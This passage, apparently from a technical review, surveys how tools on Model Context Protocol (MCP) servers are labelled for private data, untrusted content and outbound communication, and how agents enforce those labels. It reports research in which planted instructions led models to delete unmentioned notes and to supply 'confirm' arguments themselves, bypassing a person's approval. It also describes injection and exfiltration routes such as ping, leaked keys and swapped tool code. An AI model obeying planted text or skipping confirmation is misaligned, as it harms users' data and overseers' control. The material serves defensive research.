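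The ceiling matters when a cast is wrong. Suppose the cast is a language model, and text in the customer's record causes it to label the record public. With a ceiling of ({staff}, trusted), the software rejects that label and still refuses the post. But no label within that ceiling would have allowed the post, so the administrator could simply have labelled the tool private. Casts are most useful for tools that return public data on some calls and private data on others. The ceiling for such a tool has to include the public, so only the cast's accuracy prevents a leak.

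*APPA* proves that a cast can never make L more permissive, and that the final label is never more permissive than L combined with the ceilings. It also proves a stronger result, that any check that passes with labels missing would have passed with all of them in place. The stronger result holds only if every cast returns a label at least as strict as the correct one, so someone has to get the casts right instead of the labels.

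The scheme for missing labels covers what a tool returns but not what it sends. *APPA* checks an outgoing call against the requirements in that tool's contract, so if the tool has no contract, there are no requirements to check. If `post_status` were also unlabelled, it seems that nothing would trigger the cast and the record would be published. An operator adding labels gradually should therefore start with the tools that send data.

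### What APPA's evaluation tested

The researchers ran 6,600 test episodes with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark with 24 tasks involving poisoned memory, hijacked actions and data theft, for 3,600 episodes. The other 3,000 used Bench-Corp, 20 office scenarios that the researchers wrote. In one scenario, the agent checks a confidential personnel file and then has to email a routine update to the whole company. Half the episodes used a system prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions it found in documents. Programs scored each episode by what the agent had changed or sent.

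No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes that *APPA* protected. On AgentThreatBench, the protected agents completed between 64% and 77% of tasks, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 83% to 98% for ordinary agents. Attacks on the ordinary agents succeeded in 12% to 67% of episodes. On Bench-Corp, agents completed nearly as many tasks with protection (87% to 91%) as under an open policy (88% to 93%), where 30% to 38% of attacks succeeded.

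Much of this performance comes from what happens after a refusal. When *APPA* refuses a call, it lists ways to proceed, such as getting a designated authority to approve that one call, and the agent has a tool for carrying them out. The agent can also open a temporary branch of the conversation, read a stranger's text there, and bring back only answers in a fixed format, such as a number or a choice from a list. Luna completed 88% of Bench-Corp tasks with both features, 56.5% without the branches, and only 35% without the tool. No attack succeeded with either feature removed.

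The researchers also tested two configurations of Microsoft's FIDES on Bench-Corp. These completed 36% to 46% of tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded. The researchers wrote the FIDES policies themselves and did not include rules for exact recipients or the order of steps, both of which Bench-Corp tests, so the difference may reflect the policies more than the software.

They left out AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used, because current models resist its attacks without added protection. Luna followed none of the planted instructions in 160 unprotected episodes, whereas GPT-4o had followed 31%.

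None of the tests removed labels from tools or compared casts with full labels. The evaluation is good evidence that *APPA* works when contracts are accurate, but only the proof supports the claim that it can safely handle unlabelled tools.

### How many tools have no annotations

The largest count comes from MCP's official registry. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) took a snapshot of the registry on 27 July 2026 and asked every remote server in it for its list of tools. Of 9,234 servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and most of the rest failed to connect. The servers that returned tools offered 98,291 in total, and 26.0% of those tools had none of the four hints.

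One publisher, Pipeworx, accounts for 45% of the tools in the census and sets all four hints on every one. Without Pipeworx, the share of tools with no hints rises to 47.2%. The most common combination of hints (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% without Pipeworx. The overall annotation rate of 74% therefore depends heavily on one company's template.

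The census leaves out servers that run on the user's own machine, because listing their tools would have meant running their code. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 such servers at random from one package repository and tried to start each of them once, without repairs or login credentials. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. In the same test on a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, 41.5% of tools had none, so studies of well-known servers may overstate how many tools are annotated.

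However, many tools on popular servers still lack annotations. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected tool definitions from 100 servers, chosen mainly by GitHub stars. Only 325 of the 1,856 tools used the annotations field. Their search for vulnerabilities ended in February 2026, so their tool data is probably older than the other two counts.

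| Count | Servers | Tools | Tools with no annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov, all remote servers that responded | 4,838 | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| Trofimov and Novikov, without Pipeworx | 3,564 | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Afsar, random local servers | 195 | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Shi and colleagues, popular servers | 100 | 1,856 | 82.5% |

All these figures concern MCP's existing hints. No tool in any row declares P in a standard field.

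### How often a session contains an undeclared tool

Suppose a session has ten tools, and each has the same independent probability q of carrying no annotations. The probability that at least one is unannotated is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰.

With q = 0.26, the share in the whole census, this is 95%. With q = 0.472, the share without Pipeworx, it is 99.8%.

But the tools in a session aren't independent, because authors tend to annotate all of a server's tools or none of them. Of the 194 servers in Afsar's sample that offered any tools, 72 annotated every tool and the other 122 annotated none. The median server in the July census has 11 tools, so all ten tools in a session could easily come from one server.

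Counting servers makes more sense. If a user connects k servers at random from Afsar's sample, the probability that at least one has no annotations is 1 − (72/194)ᵏ, which is 63% for one server, 86% for two and 95% for three.

Even this estimate assumes that the servers are independent. Pipeworx alone runs 1,274 servers, and a user who connected ten of them would have only annotated tools. A company that writes its own servers is also likely to annotate them all the same way. The percentages are therefore a rough guide, and only for someone who combines a few local servers from unrelated authors.

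A host that assumed P, U and E for every unannotated tool would refuse all those sessions before they started. But missing annotations cluster by server, so an administrator can fix all of a server's tools at once by labeling that server by hand.

### What hosts do with annotations

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how often a person gets to approve a destructive tool call. They counted a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

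The study drew tools from 1,000 code repositories in the official registry: the 200 with the most stars and 800 others chosen at random. A program flagged tools that looked destructive, for example those with a verb such as "delete" in their names. Two language models then read the code of 366 flagged tools, and a third settled their disagreements. This left 269 destructive tools. Human annotators checked a sample of 60 and agreed with the models on how 58 of them handle confirmation.

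An AI coding agent traced the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents) to find out what happens by default when a model calls an MCP tool. A second agent, made by a different company, traced 20 of them and reached the same result each time.

Of the 41 hosts, 32 have no approval step by default, including all 16 kits. Seven normally prompt before calls, and one, Qwen Code, lets a language model decide. Only Codex CLI decides from annotations. It skips the prompt if a tool's annotations mark it as non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world. It prompts for everything else, including unannotated tools. VS Code, one of the seven that prompt, makes an exception for read-only tools. Setting `destructiveHint` to true made no difference in 39 of the hosts.

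Yao and colleagues also tested four of the kits with a server whose `delete_note` tool carried a destructive annotation. They planted an instruction to delete a second note that the user hadn't mentioned. Models attempted that deletion 180 times and succeeded every time. When the server required a `confirm` argument instead, the models supplied it themselves in 127 of the 169 attempts where the planted text hadn't mentioned it.

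The researchers then paired each destructive tool with each host and calculated how often the call would run without a person's approval. They also calculated the effect of three possible changes. One involves elicitation, an MCP feature that lets a server send the user a question through the host. The table gives the results for the 25 applications.

| Default behaviour | Destructive pairs with no approval | Harmless pairs where the user gets a prompt |
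|---|---|---|
| As found | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host shows the user servers' questions | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless annotations mark the tool as safe | 5.4% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person confirms | 0% | 32.5% |

Prompting unless a tool has a safe annotation combines the worst-case assumption with asking a person. It works well because most destructive tools have no such annotation. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools annotated as read-only or non-destructive. However, users would also see prompts for 82.6% of the harmless pairs, and people who see that many prompts may stop reading them. The approach in the last row avoids the extra prompts, but servers would refuse 71% of the destructive pairs because most hosts can't relay the question to the user.

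The program missed many destructive tools, and including them raises the 5.4% estimate to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. The harmless pairs cover only tools that the program flagged as suspicious and the models then cleared, not everyday search tools. The estimates count every host equally, however many users it has. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the 60.7% estimate to 47.5%.

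The study is about destructive actions, which it defines to include sending a message but exclude any tool that only reads. The rule that cuts unapproved pairs to 5.4% would still let the read-only tools `search_mail` and `web_fetch` run without a prompt, so the improvement isn't evidence that the rule protects against the lethal trifecta.

A larger survey, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026), found a similar lack of approval steps. It used language models to classify 1,723 applications on GitHub. Of these, 37.2% contain a step that waits for the user's approval before a tool runs, though it may not be on by default. More of them, 77.2%, let users choose in advance which servers or tools are active. The other 20.0% have neither control, so the model can call an unlabelled tool as freely as a fully labelled one.

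### Tools that escape declaration

Many hosts have built-in tools, such as a shell or a file editor. No MCP server lists them, so they have no MCP annotations and the counts above exclude them. A coding agent whose only MCP tool is a calculator may still have P, U and E through its shell. The host's developers know what the shell can do, so they can label it themselves and include it in every check.

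An unrestricted shell fails the static check if it is labeled accurately, so developers have to restrict what the shell can do. According to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, Codex CLI relies on the operating system's sandbox, regardless of the annotations. If the sandbox blocks network access, the shell loses E, and its label can be updated. LobeHub, one of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined, instead prompts the user about blacklisted shell commands and about paths to files with login credentials. A blacklist is less reliable because its developers have to think of every command that can send data. Claude Code's developers, for example, overlooked `ping`.

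A single declaration can also stand for thousands of tools. Glama's *Entreprises Fr*, a page in a directory of MCP servers, describes a Pipeworx tool that takes a plain-language question and passes it to one of 3,745 tools. The Pipeworx tool's annotations mark it as read-only, open-world, idempotent and non-destructive. Its name doesn't indicate to a host which of the 3,745 will run, so the annotations would have to be accurate for even the riskiest of them.

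Tools can also arrive after the user has set up the agent. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that hosts detect changes to a server when they reconnect to it, for example after the user restarts or re-enables it. If this happens during a conversation, a new tool can join a session whose S is already {P, U}. If that tool has no label, marking it unknown doesn't help, because the host has to decide immediately whether the tool might send data out, and can only ask or refuse.

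Many hosts also let users turn confirmation off. The same paper distinguishes a basic auto-run mode, which runs every tool from every configured server, from a detailed mode, which runs only the tools and servers the user has selected. In basic mode, a new tool can run before the user has seen its name. This can also happen in detailed mode if the user has approved the tool's whole server, but if the user approves tools individually, the new tool can't auto-run until the user adds it.

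## Who writes declarations and whether they can be believed

A host can easily detect a missing label, but it can't tell a false label from a true one just by reading it. A label that omits E, for example, doesn't show whether its author checked the tool's code, guessed or lied. The host has to judge the label by what its author knew about the tool and what they stood to gain from an error.

### Four possible authors

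A tool called `convert_pdf` turns a PDF file into plain text. Its developer knows whether the code converts the file on the user's machine or uploads it somewhere. The company that installs the tool knows its PDFs are confidential contracts. A reviewer at a registry (a public catalogue of servers) can read the published code but has never seen the contracts. A language model has only the information in its input, usually the tool's definition and sometimes its code.

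| Author | What the author knows | What a wrong label would gain them | What the work costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool developer | what the code does and which machines it contacts | fewer prompts for users, or access to data if the developer is an attacker | minutes per tool, once for all customers |
| Deploying organisation | which data is confidential and who counts as external | fewer interruptions, at the risk of its own data | every organisation repeats it for every tool |
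| Registry reviewer | the published code | a bigger catalogue and faster approvals | skilled work for every new version |
| Language model | whatever is in its input | nothing, but a dishonest developer can mislead it | a few model calls per tool, plus a person's check |

The deploying organisation has the best reason to label tools accurately, because it is harmed when data leaks. But needless refusals also harm it, and it can stop them quickly by relabelling a tool. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that records how information moves between tools and blocks certain flows according to the tools' labels. In a test on ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked two, both because the agent had read Wikipedia before trying to record health data or register an appointment. The researchers say a real deployment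 could avoid this by labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted. But the label that caused the refusals was accurate, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

Ji and colleagues would prefer developers or service providers to do the labelling, since they have the internal specifications. They can label U, E and the destinations, but the organisation still has to add P, because the developer of `convert_pdf` can't know whose contracts the tool will read.

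### Letting a language model write the labels

Few organisations will label hundreds of tools by hand, so Ji and colleagues had a language model draft the labels for people to correct. Each tool gets five labels. "Privacy", which is close to P, records whether the tool returns personal information. "Integrity", which is the same as U, records whether the result may contain malicious content. The other three describe what the tool acts on, what kind of action it takes and how much harm the action could do.

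To test the method, they used the 80 tools in InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. They gave o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, a description of each tool with its inputs and outputs. Human annotators labelled the tools independently from the same information. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of labels on which the model and the people agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

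| Label | Possible values | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Object | local, external, physical | 1.00 |
| Action | read, write, execute | 0.89 |
| Sensitivity | low, moderate, high | 0.77 |
| Privacy | general, personal | 0.87 |
| Integrity | trusted, unfiltered | 0.92 |

If half of the 80 tools returned personal data, a kappa of 0.87 would mean that the model and the annotators disagreed about roughly five tools. Ji and colleagues also report an overall kappa of 0.95, which is higher than four of the five separate figures. This is probably because pooling labels with different sets of values lowers the agreement expected by chance, so the separate figures are more informative.

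Agreement was lowest on sensitivity, where a wrong label can stop a rule from applying. The model rated `WebBrowserNavigateTo`, which opens a web page, as low, while the annotators rated it as moderate because it could lead the user to a phishing site. SEAgent's main rule against prompt injection covers only tools of moderate or high sensitivity, so it would never apply to this tool under the model's label.

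These figures measure agreement between the two sets of labels, not whether either is correct. Neither the model nor the annotators read any code, so if a tool's description left out an upload, both would have missed it. Some descriptions contain too little information to label a tool. Ji and colleagues didn't label another benchmark because the tools had functional descriptions but no information about their data sources or implementation.

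The five labels also don't fully cover P and E. "Personal" covers health records, schedules and passwords, but not a company's unpublished sales figures, which are confidential but not personal. No label corresponds to E. The rule against data theft names `send_email` instead, so it wouldn't apply to a tool that leaks the same data through a web address.

Invariant Labs and the security company Snyk also use inferred labels in their toxic flow analysis, which looks for sequences of tools that could carry private data to an attacker. Developers write their own tools' descriptions, so a dishonest developer could mislead any method that infers labels from them. The developer could describe a tool that uploads data as local, or add a sentence instructing the labelling model to mark the tool as safe.

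### The dispute over untrusted hints

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) designers argued about this before they adopted annotations, and the maintainers' March 2026 post quotes the discussion. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered what a host would do with a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even `title`, the display name, though he considered this most important for fields that describe how a tool operates.

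As a compromise, the specification defines every annotation as a hint and instructs hosts to treat hints as untrusted by default. Each host can decide how much weight to give a hint based on the information it has about the server.

This answers Spahr-Summers's question for a company that runs its own servers behind a login, since the company can hold whoever wrote the labels to account. It doesn't help a host decide whether to trust a server from the internet. The maintainers concede that most hosts trust all installed servers equally. On those hosts, a user who installs a server to convert one file in effect vouches for all its annotations.

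Hosmer's rule does not weaken security with the current hints, because a host that ignores one uses MCP's cautious default instead. The rule would be harmful for a field such as the proposed `egressHint` if omitting the field meant that the tool sends nothing, because a host that ignored an untrusted server's warning would then treat a dangerous tool as harmless.

The maintainers also point out that a policy engine can use imperfect hints if it checks them against other signals. For example, a host could ask a language model for a second label and treat the tool as having every capability that either the developer or the model lists. The host would then miss E only if both left it out. But both will often leave it out, because the model usually learns about the tool from the developer's description. The second label is much more useful if the model reads the code.

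Trust in a server's operator also isn't enough, because an honest operator can publish an outdated or careless label.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

Two studies compared what developers write about MCP servers with what the code does. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, examined 10,240 servers with a program called MCPDiFF. It works in three steps:

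1. It parses the code and traces which functions call which others.
2. A language model summarises what each chain of functions does, and also which features the server's README and manifest describe.
3. The program turns the summaries into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and calculates how many of the features in the code have a match in the documentation.

MCPDiFF ignores features that are documented but missing from the code, because the researchers were looking for hidden behaviour. They found a full match between documentation and code for 5,303 servers and a match of at least 80% for another 3,544. The match was between 40% and 80% for 1,079 servers and below 40% for 314. These last two groups make up 13.6% of the sample.

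Some of the undocumented functions could do serious damage. `longport-mcp` connects to a trading service, but its documentation doesn't mention the functions that submit and cancel orders. The documentation of `zerops-mcp` describes read-only access to GitHub, but its code has a function that changes user information. `mcpx-py`, a framework for building MCP software, has an undocumented function that can terminate any process on the machine.

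Popularity was a poor guide to accuracy. Among servers with fewer than ten stars on GitHub, 53.5% had a full match, compared with 29.1% of those with 1,000 to 9,999 stars. Popular projects may have more features to document. The worst mismatches were rarer among more popular servers, and none of the 19 most popular had a match below 40%.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared individual tools instead of whole servers. Their program, DCIChecker, extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. For each tool, it collected the name, input schema and description that the model would see. It also collected the tool's main function, the functions it calls (up to three levels deep), and any sensitive operations such as network requests.

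DCIChecker then asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether the description is consistent with the code and, separately, whether it is inconsistent, because the wording of a question can bias a model's answer. If the answers differ, a third query asks the model to weigh the reasons given for each. On a sample of 400 real tools, the model found only 47% of the mismatches when asked the first question alone. When asked the second alone, it found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged had no mismatch. Combining the two questions found 97% of the mismatches, and 96% of the flagged tools had one.

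| | Li and colleagues | Shi, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 10,240 servers | 19,200 tools on 2,214 Python servers |
| Text compared with the code | README and manifest | each tool's name, schema and description |
| Counts promised features that don't exist | no | yes |
| Main result | 13.6% of servers match by less than 80% | 9.9% of tools have a mismatch |

DCIChecker found 1,907 mismatched tools, which is 9.9% of all the tools and 11.2% of the 17,030 it could compare. Another 2,170 tools had no description. Thirty-five percent of the servers had at least one mismatched tool.

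The real mismatch rate is probably somewhat higher. DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 tools in the accuracy test, so mismatches were far more common in the test than among tools in general. Human reviewers found mismatches in five of the 200 tools that the program had passed. If the same share holds for all the tools it passed, it missed about 380 mismatches. Adding these and subtracting the false alarms gives a rate of about 13% of the tools compared, which means that DCIChecker finds about 83% of mismatches in practice. These estimates are rough because they are based on only five missed cases.

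About three-quarters of the mismatches concern what the tool is for. The most common kind, at 35.4% of all mismatches, is a description that overstates what the code does. In another kind, the code performs a different task from the one described. One tool, for example, is described as giving weather forecasts but looks up exchange rates. The other quarter are undeclared side effects, in which a tool performs the described task but also changes something, uses a lot of resources or sends data out.

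Several cases would have given a host a false picture of the risk:

- A tool that claims to convert PDF files locally uploads them to an outside service.
- A tool described as repeating a message adds a secret key from the machine's settings to its reply.
- A tool for submitting orders to an exchange promises to ask the user for approval, but submits the order immediately.
- A tool that claims to run database queries "safely" runs any command and saves the changes.

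Security scanners missed most mismatches. Snyk's Agent Scan flagged 50 of the 197 mismatched tools in the real-world sample at medium severity or higher. It looks for risks to agents in general, so this result doesn't test its labels for toxic flows. Shi, Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt MCPDiFF from its published description, and their version caught 90 of the 197. Li and colleagues report no accuracy test of their own, so their 13.6% is less certain than the figures from DCIChecker.

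### What the mismatches imply about annotations

Neither study looked at annotations, so neither 9.9% nor 13.6% is the rate of false labels. A tool with an inaccurate description can still have correct labels. The weather tool that returns exchange rates would probably have the same labels if it returned the weather, because it reads from an outside service either way. A tool described as searching cloud storage that searches only local files might have labels that are too cautious.

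A tool's label can also be wrong when its description is accurate. "Fetches a web page" accurately describes `web_fetch`, but its author could easily forget that fetching also sends data. To find how often labels are false, researchers would have to compare the annotation fields with the code, as Yao and colleagues did for destructive tools. They found that some of these tools were annotated as safe.

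The gap is even wider for MCPDiFF, because the host doesn't receive the README. A server whose README leaves out trading may still list a tool called `submit_order` with an accurate name and accurate annotations.

The studies suggest that labels inferred from descriptions can be incomplete. A model that read only the tools' descriptions would leave out E for the PDF converter and P for the message tool. DCIChecker shows that a model can often find such errors if it also has the code. Published packages can be checked this way, but the operator of a remote server can run code that nobody else has seen.

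Mismatches are also concentrated on a few servers, with 183 servers (8.3% of the total) containing 60.3% of the mismatched tools. On servers with more than one mismatched tool, about two-thirds of those tools share the server's most common type of mismatch, perhaps because the developer reused a template. A host that finds one false label should therefore distrust the labels on the server's other tools until someone has checked them.

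### Tools that change after approval

A label describes a tool as it was when the label was written. Suppose `convert_pdf` originally ran on the user's machine, and its label correctly omitted E. A later version sends files to a faster online service. If the developer forgets to update the label, it becomes false. A dishonest developer can do this deliberately, by waiting until users have approved the harmless version and then adding the upload without changing the label.

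Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes several ways a tool can change after the host first connects. A read-only tool might later modify data, ask for personal information in a new argument, or contact more outside services. The server's identity stays the same, so checking who runs it would not reveal these changes. Metere proposes a separate monitor that records the first definition it receives for each tool and compares later definitions with it.

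A host can do this with a fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, which is a short value calculated from a text that changes if any character does:

1. When someone approves a tool, the host calculates a fingerprint of its name, description, schemas and annotations. It stores this with the label and the server's verified identity.
2. Whenever the host receives the tool list again, it recalculates the fingerprint.
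3. If the two differ, the host stops using the label and treats the tool as undeclared until someone has reviewed the change.

The record has to include the server's identity. Otherwise, an attacker's server could offer a tool with the same name and definition and inherit the approval.

Fingerprints of this kind detect any change to the definition, including a corrected spelling mistake. If every correction leads to a prompt, users will soon approve changes without reading them. The host could show fewer prompts by having a model label the new definition and asking a person only if the label changes. It shouldn't ignore changes to the description, because the agent's model reads the description and an attacker could add instructions to it.

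The more serious problem is that the code can change while the definition stays the same. The new version of `convert_pdf` could keep the same name, description and annotations, and so have the same fingerprint. If the server runs on the user's machine, the host can also fingerprint the installed package and refuse to run any other version. Many users don't have this protection. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% tell users to run code directly from a GitHub address without checking its integrity.

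A host cannot fingerprint the code on a remote server, because the server's operator can replace the program without sending the host anything new. Even a fixed local package may send its requests to an online service whose behaviour changes. If a tool was malicious from the start, the host will have recorded the malicious version.

### Signing the declaration

A digital signature lets a host verify who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since. Metere's company, Enclawed, uses signatures to decide which MCP servers its agent may contact:

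1. The server's publisher writes a short document with the server's identity, version and clearance, which is the most sensitive level of data the server may handle. The publisher signs it with a private key.
2. The server makes the document available at a fixed web address.
3. Before any tool call, the host fetches the document. It checks that it knows the key, that the key hasn't expired and that the key's owner is entitled to vouch for that level.
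4. It verifies the signature and checks that the clearance is high enough for the data. If the document names the addresses where it is valid, the server's own address must be among them.
5. The host looks up the requested tool in its own list of allowed tools for that server, and refuses any tool that isn't there.

The signature proves that the publisher assigned a certain clearance to the server, but not that the server should have it, and it doesn't cover what each tool does. Metere lists clearance for individual tools and a way to revoke compromised keys as future work. Metere also states that the system can't stop an approved server from misbehaving within its allowed tools.

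Metere tested the checks by having a language model invent ways around them. The host rejected all 27,025 disguised tool names and all 14,378 forged documents. These results are good evidence that the software compares names exactly and verifies signatures correctly, but they don't show whether a validly signed clearance is accurate.

Signatures also depend on publishers taking part. Enclawed built the system to use Google's server for Gmail, but Google doesn't publish a clearance document. Enclawed therefore signs its own list of the Gmail tools that its agent may use, such as searching messages and creating drafts. Here the deploying organisation writes the declaration, and the signature only protects the declaration's contents from later tampering.

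Maloyan and Namiot propose certificates issued by third parties. In AttestMCP, their extension to MCP, companies such as Anthropic or Cursor would issue a certificate after checking that the applicant controls a web domain or a package registry account. The check establishes who the applicant is but doesn't cover the code. The capabilities listed in the sample certificate, "resources" and "tools", are features of the protocol, so a server that reads medical records and a calculator could list the same ones.

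In 847 attack scenarios with three models from 2024, AttestMCP reduced the rate of successful attacks from 52.8% to 12.4%. But it also restricts the flow of data between servers, which appears to explain much of the improvement. For attacks that spread from one server to another, Maloyan and Namiot report a success rate of 61.3% without restrictions, 31.7% if the user has to approve each flow, and 8.7% if the host forbids all flows. They also report 8.7% for AttestMCP. They don't report how much the certificates reduce attacks by themselves.

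A genuine, certified server will fetch a web page and pass on the instructions an attacker has planted in it, so the attacker doesn't need a false certificate.

### Review by a registry

A registry could check declarations before users install anything. Shi, Zhang and colleagues recommend that registries demand evidence that a tool's description matches its code, reject clear mismatches and display the results to users. A review that covered labels too might work as follows:

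1. The developer submits the code and a declaration for each tool.
2. A program such as DCIChecker compares them and flags possible mismatches.
3. A person examines the flagged tools and asks the developer to correct the code or the declaration.
4. The registry signs the approved declarations together with a fingerprint of the code.

The signature would then mean more than it does in the systems above, because someone would have compared the declaration with a particular version of the code. When the developer publishes a new version, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the registry has to repeat the review.

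Based on its results, DCIChecker would flag about 112 of every 1,000 tools with descriptions, including four or five false alarms. It would pass the other 888, about 22 of which would have a mismatch. A registry could therefore concentrate its reviewers on the flagged tools, but it couldn't guarantee that the rest had no mismatches.

Those error rates come from tools whose authors mostly had no reason to hide anything from a language model. The researchers also tested 280 artificial mismatches, which a model drafted and a person selected, but didn't design them to evade detection. An attacker could keep revising a malicious tool until the program passed it, especially if the program is public. The program follows function calls only three levels deep, so an attacker might hide an upload at the fourth level.

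Li and colleagues found that the share of servers with a match below 80% varied across existing marketplaces, from 11.3% in one to 13.6% in another and 22.3% in a third. They didn't investigate whether reviewing explained the differences, and the marketplaces may instead attract different developers.

A registry that approves a remote server can review the code the developer submits but can't confirm that the server runs that code.

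### Limits generated from the declaration

A host can avoid having to believe some declarations by making them true. If `convert_pdf` declares that it reads one folder and contacts no other machine, the host can generate a sandbox from the declaration:

1. The host starts the server in a closed environment where only that folder is visible.
2. It blocks all network access, including the lookup of machine names, which an attacker could use to send out data as in the `ping` attack.
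3. If the tool tries to upload a file, the operating system refuses. The conversion fails, and the host can report that the tool attempted something it hadn't declared.

SAMOS's optional annotations for addresses and file paths serve this purpose. A sandbox also changes the developer's incentives. Normally, leaving out E means fewer prompts and more satisfied users. In a sandbox, a tool that uploads data won't work unless it declares E, so the developer has to declare the upload to get any users.

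But a developer can also declare too much. If `convert_pdf` lists every folder and every website, the sandbox will permit access to all of them and the tool will never violate its declaration. Someone still has to decide whether a PDF converter needs that access. Data sent to an approved destination may still be unsafe. If the developer declares the address of an online conversion service, the sandbox lets the tool send the contracts there and can't control what the service does with them.

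File and network limits can't establish P or U either. The operating system can confine a tool to a folder, but it can't determine whether the files there are confidential or whether a stranger wrote them. The tool that added a secret key to its reply needed no network access, because the reply went back to the model through the normal channel. The model could then pass the key to another tool that sends data. To prevent this, the host would also have to keep the key out of the sandbox. SAMOS can do this because its annotations cover environment variables, where programs often store keys.

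A sandbox also usually covers a whole server, which may offer many tools. If one server provides both `read_file` and `web_fetch`, its sandbox has to allow both file and network access. The code behind `read_file` could then send a file out, even though its declaration omits E. To enforce each tool's declaration separately, the developer or the host would have to run the tools in separate processes.

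With a remote server, the host can still only refuse to send the data.

### Having a compiler check the code

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which the agent must write short Scala programs instead of calling tools one at a time. Before each program runs, a compiler checks what it does with private data.

In this work, a capability is a value in the program that gives access to something, such as a file or a network connection. A program that doesn't hold the capability for a file can't open that file. Scala's compiler can also record, in each function's type, which capabilities it uses. A function that uses none is called pure. It can calculate a result but can't write a file, contact a website or otherwise affect anything outside itself.

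TACIT uses this to protect private data as follows:

1. An administrator designates certain folders as classified. When the agent's program reads a file there, it receives the text inside a wrapper called `Classified`.
2. The program can process the text only by passing a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts only pure functions. The result comes back inside another wrapper.
3. The compiler works out which capabilities the function uses. It accepts a function that counts the words in a contract. It rejects one that writes the contract to an ordinary file, because the capability for that file appears in the function's type.
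4. If the program prints the result, the agent receives only a row of asterisks, while the user sees the actual text through a separate channel.

The agent can also send classified text to a second, trusted model, for example to summarise it. The summary stays in a wrapper, so the agent can save it to a classified file without reading it. This is similar to FIDES's hidden variables, except that TACIT rejects a forbidden program before any of it runs.

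The compiler derives the capabilities of the agent's own code from the program, so nobody has to write or trust a label for that code. Odersky and colleagues assume that the model may be working for the attacker, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's honesty either.

The researchers tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, and added 11 tasks in which the user asks for the secrets directly or under a pretext. With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed a secret in any of the 131 trials. Without it, Sonnet revealed secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper and MiniMax completed 90.0%, both more than without it. When the researchers adapted AgentDojo's four settings to TACIT, one injection succeeded.

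Agents performed about as well writing programs as they did calling tools. On simulated customer service tasks, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better with TACIT. On a set of real programming problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions that the compiler doesn't check. The compiler must be correct, and its tracking of capabilities is still experimental. TACIT's library of about 1,000 lines, which connects the agent's programs to files and the network, must also be correct. Programmers can mark parts of a library as safe even when those parts use features that the compiler can't check, and the programmers are then responsible for making sure that code is safe. The trusted model must not retain the text it receives.

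The check is also limited to the Scala program. If the agent is allowed to run an outside command, the compiler has no information about what that command does, so Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific commands and adding a sandbox. A program could still leak a small amount of information by taking longer when a secret has a certain value. An injected instruction can also influence the agent within the limits of its capabilities. For example, if the agent may write to an ordinary file, an attacker can try to make it write something false there.

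External tools still need declarations. To offer an existing tool through TACIT, someone writes a Scala version of its interface, which took a few hundred lines for each of the customer service settings. That person chooses the type of each result. If they declare that `search_mail` returns ordinary text instead of `Classified` text, the compiler will accept a program that posts the user's mail on a public page.

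## What enforcement on declarations prevents and what it costs

Accurate labels are useful only if the checks built on them stop leaks and still let agents finish their work. Researchers have measured both on simulated tasks, but in most of these tests the software labelled individual pieces of data as well as tools, so the results are weaker evidence for plain P, U and E flags than they appear.

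### Leaks between servers with no attacker

In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents carry passwords and access keys from one place to another when nobody is attacking them. They wrote 147 tasks for an agent connected to eight MCP servers, including a file system, a database, a browser and a shell. They planted fake credentials where the agent would come across them, and counted a leak when one of those strings appeared in a later write. They collected 3,615 runs across five models.

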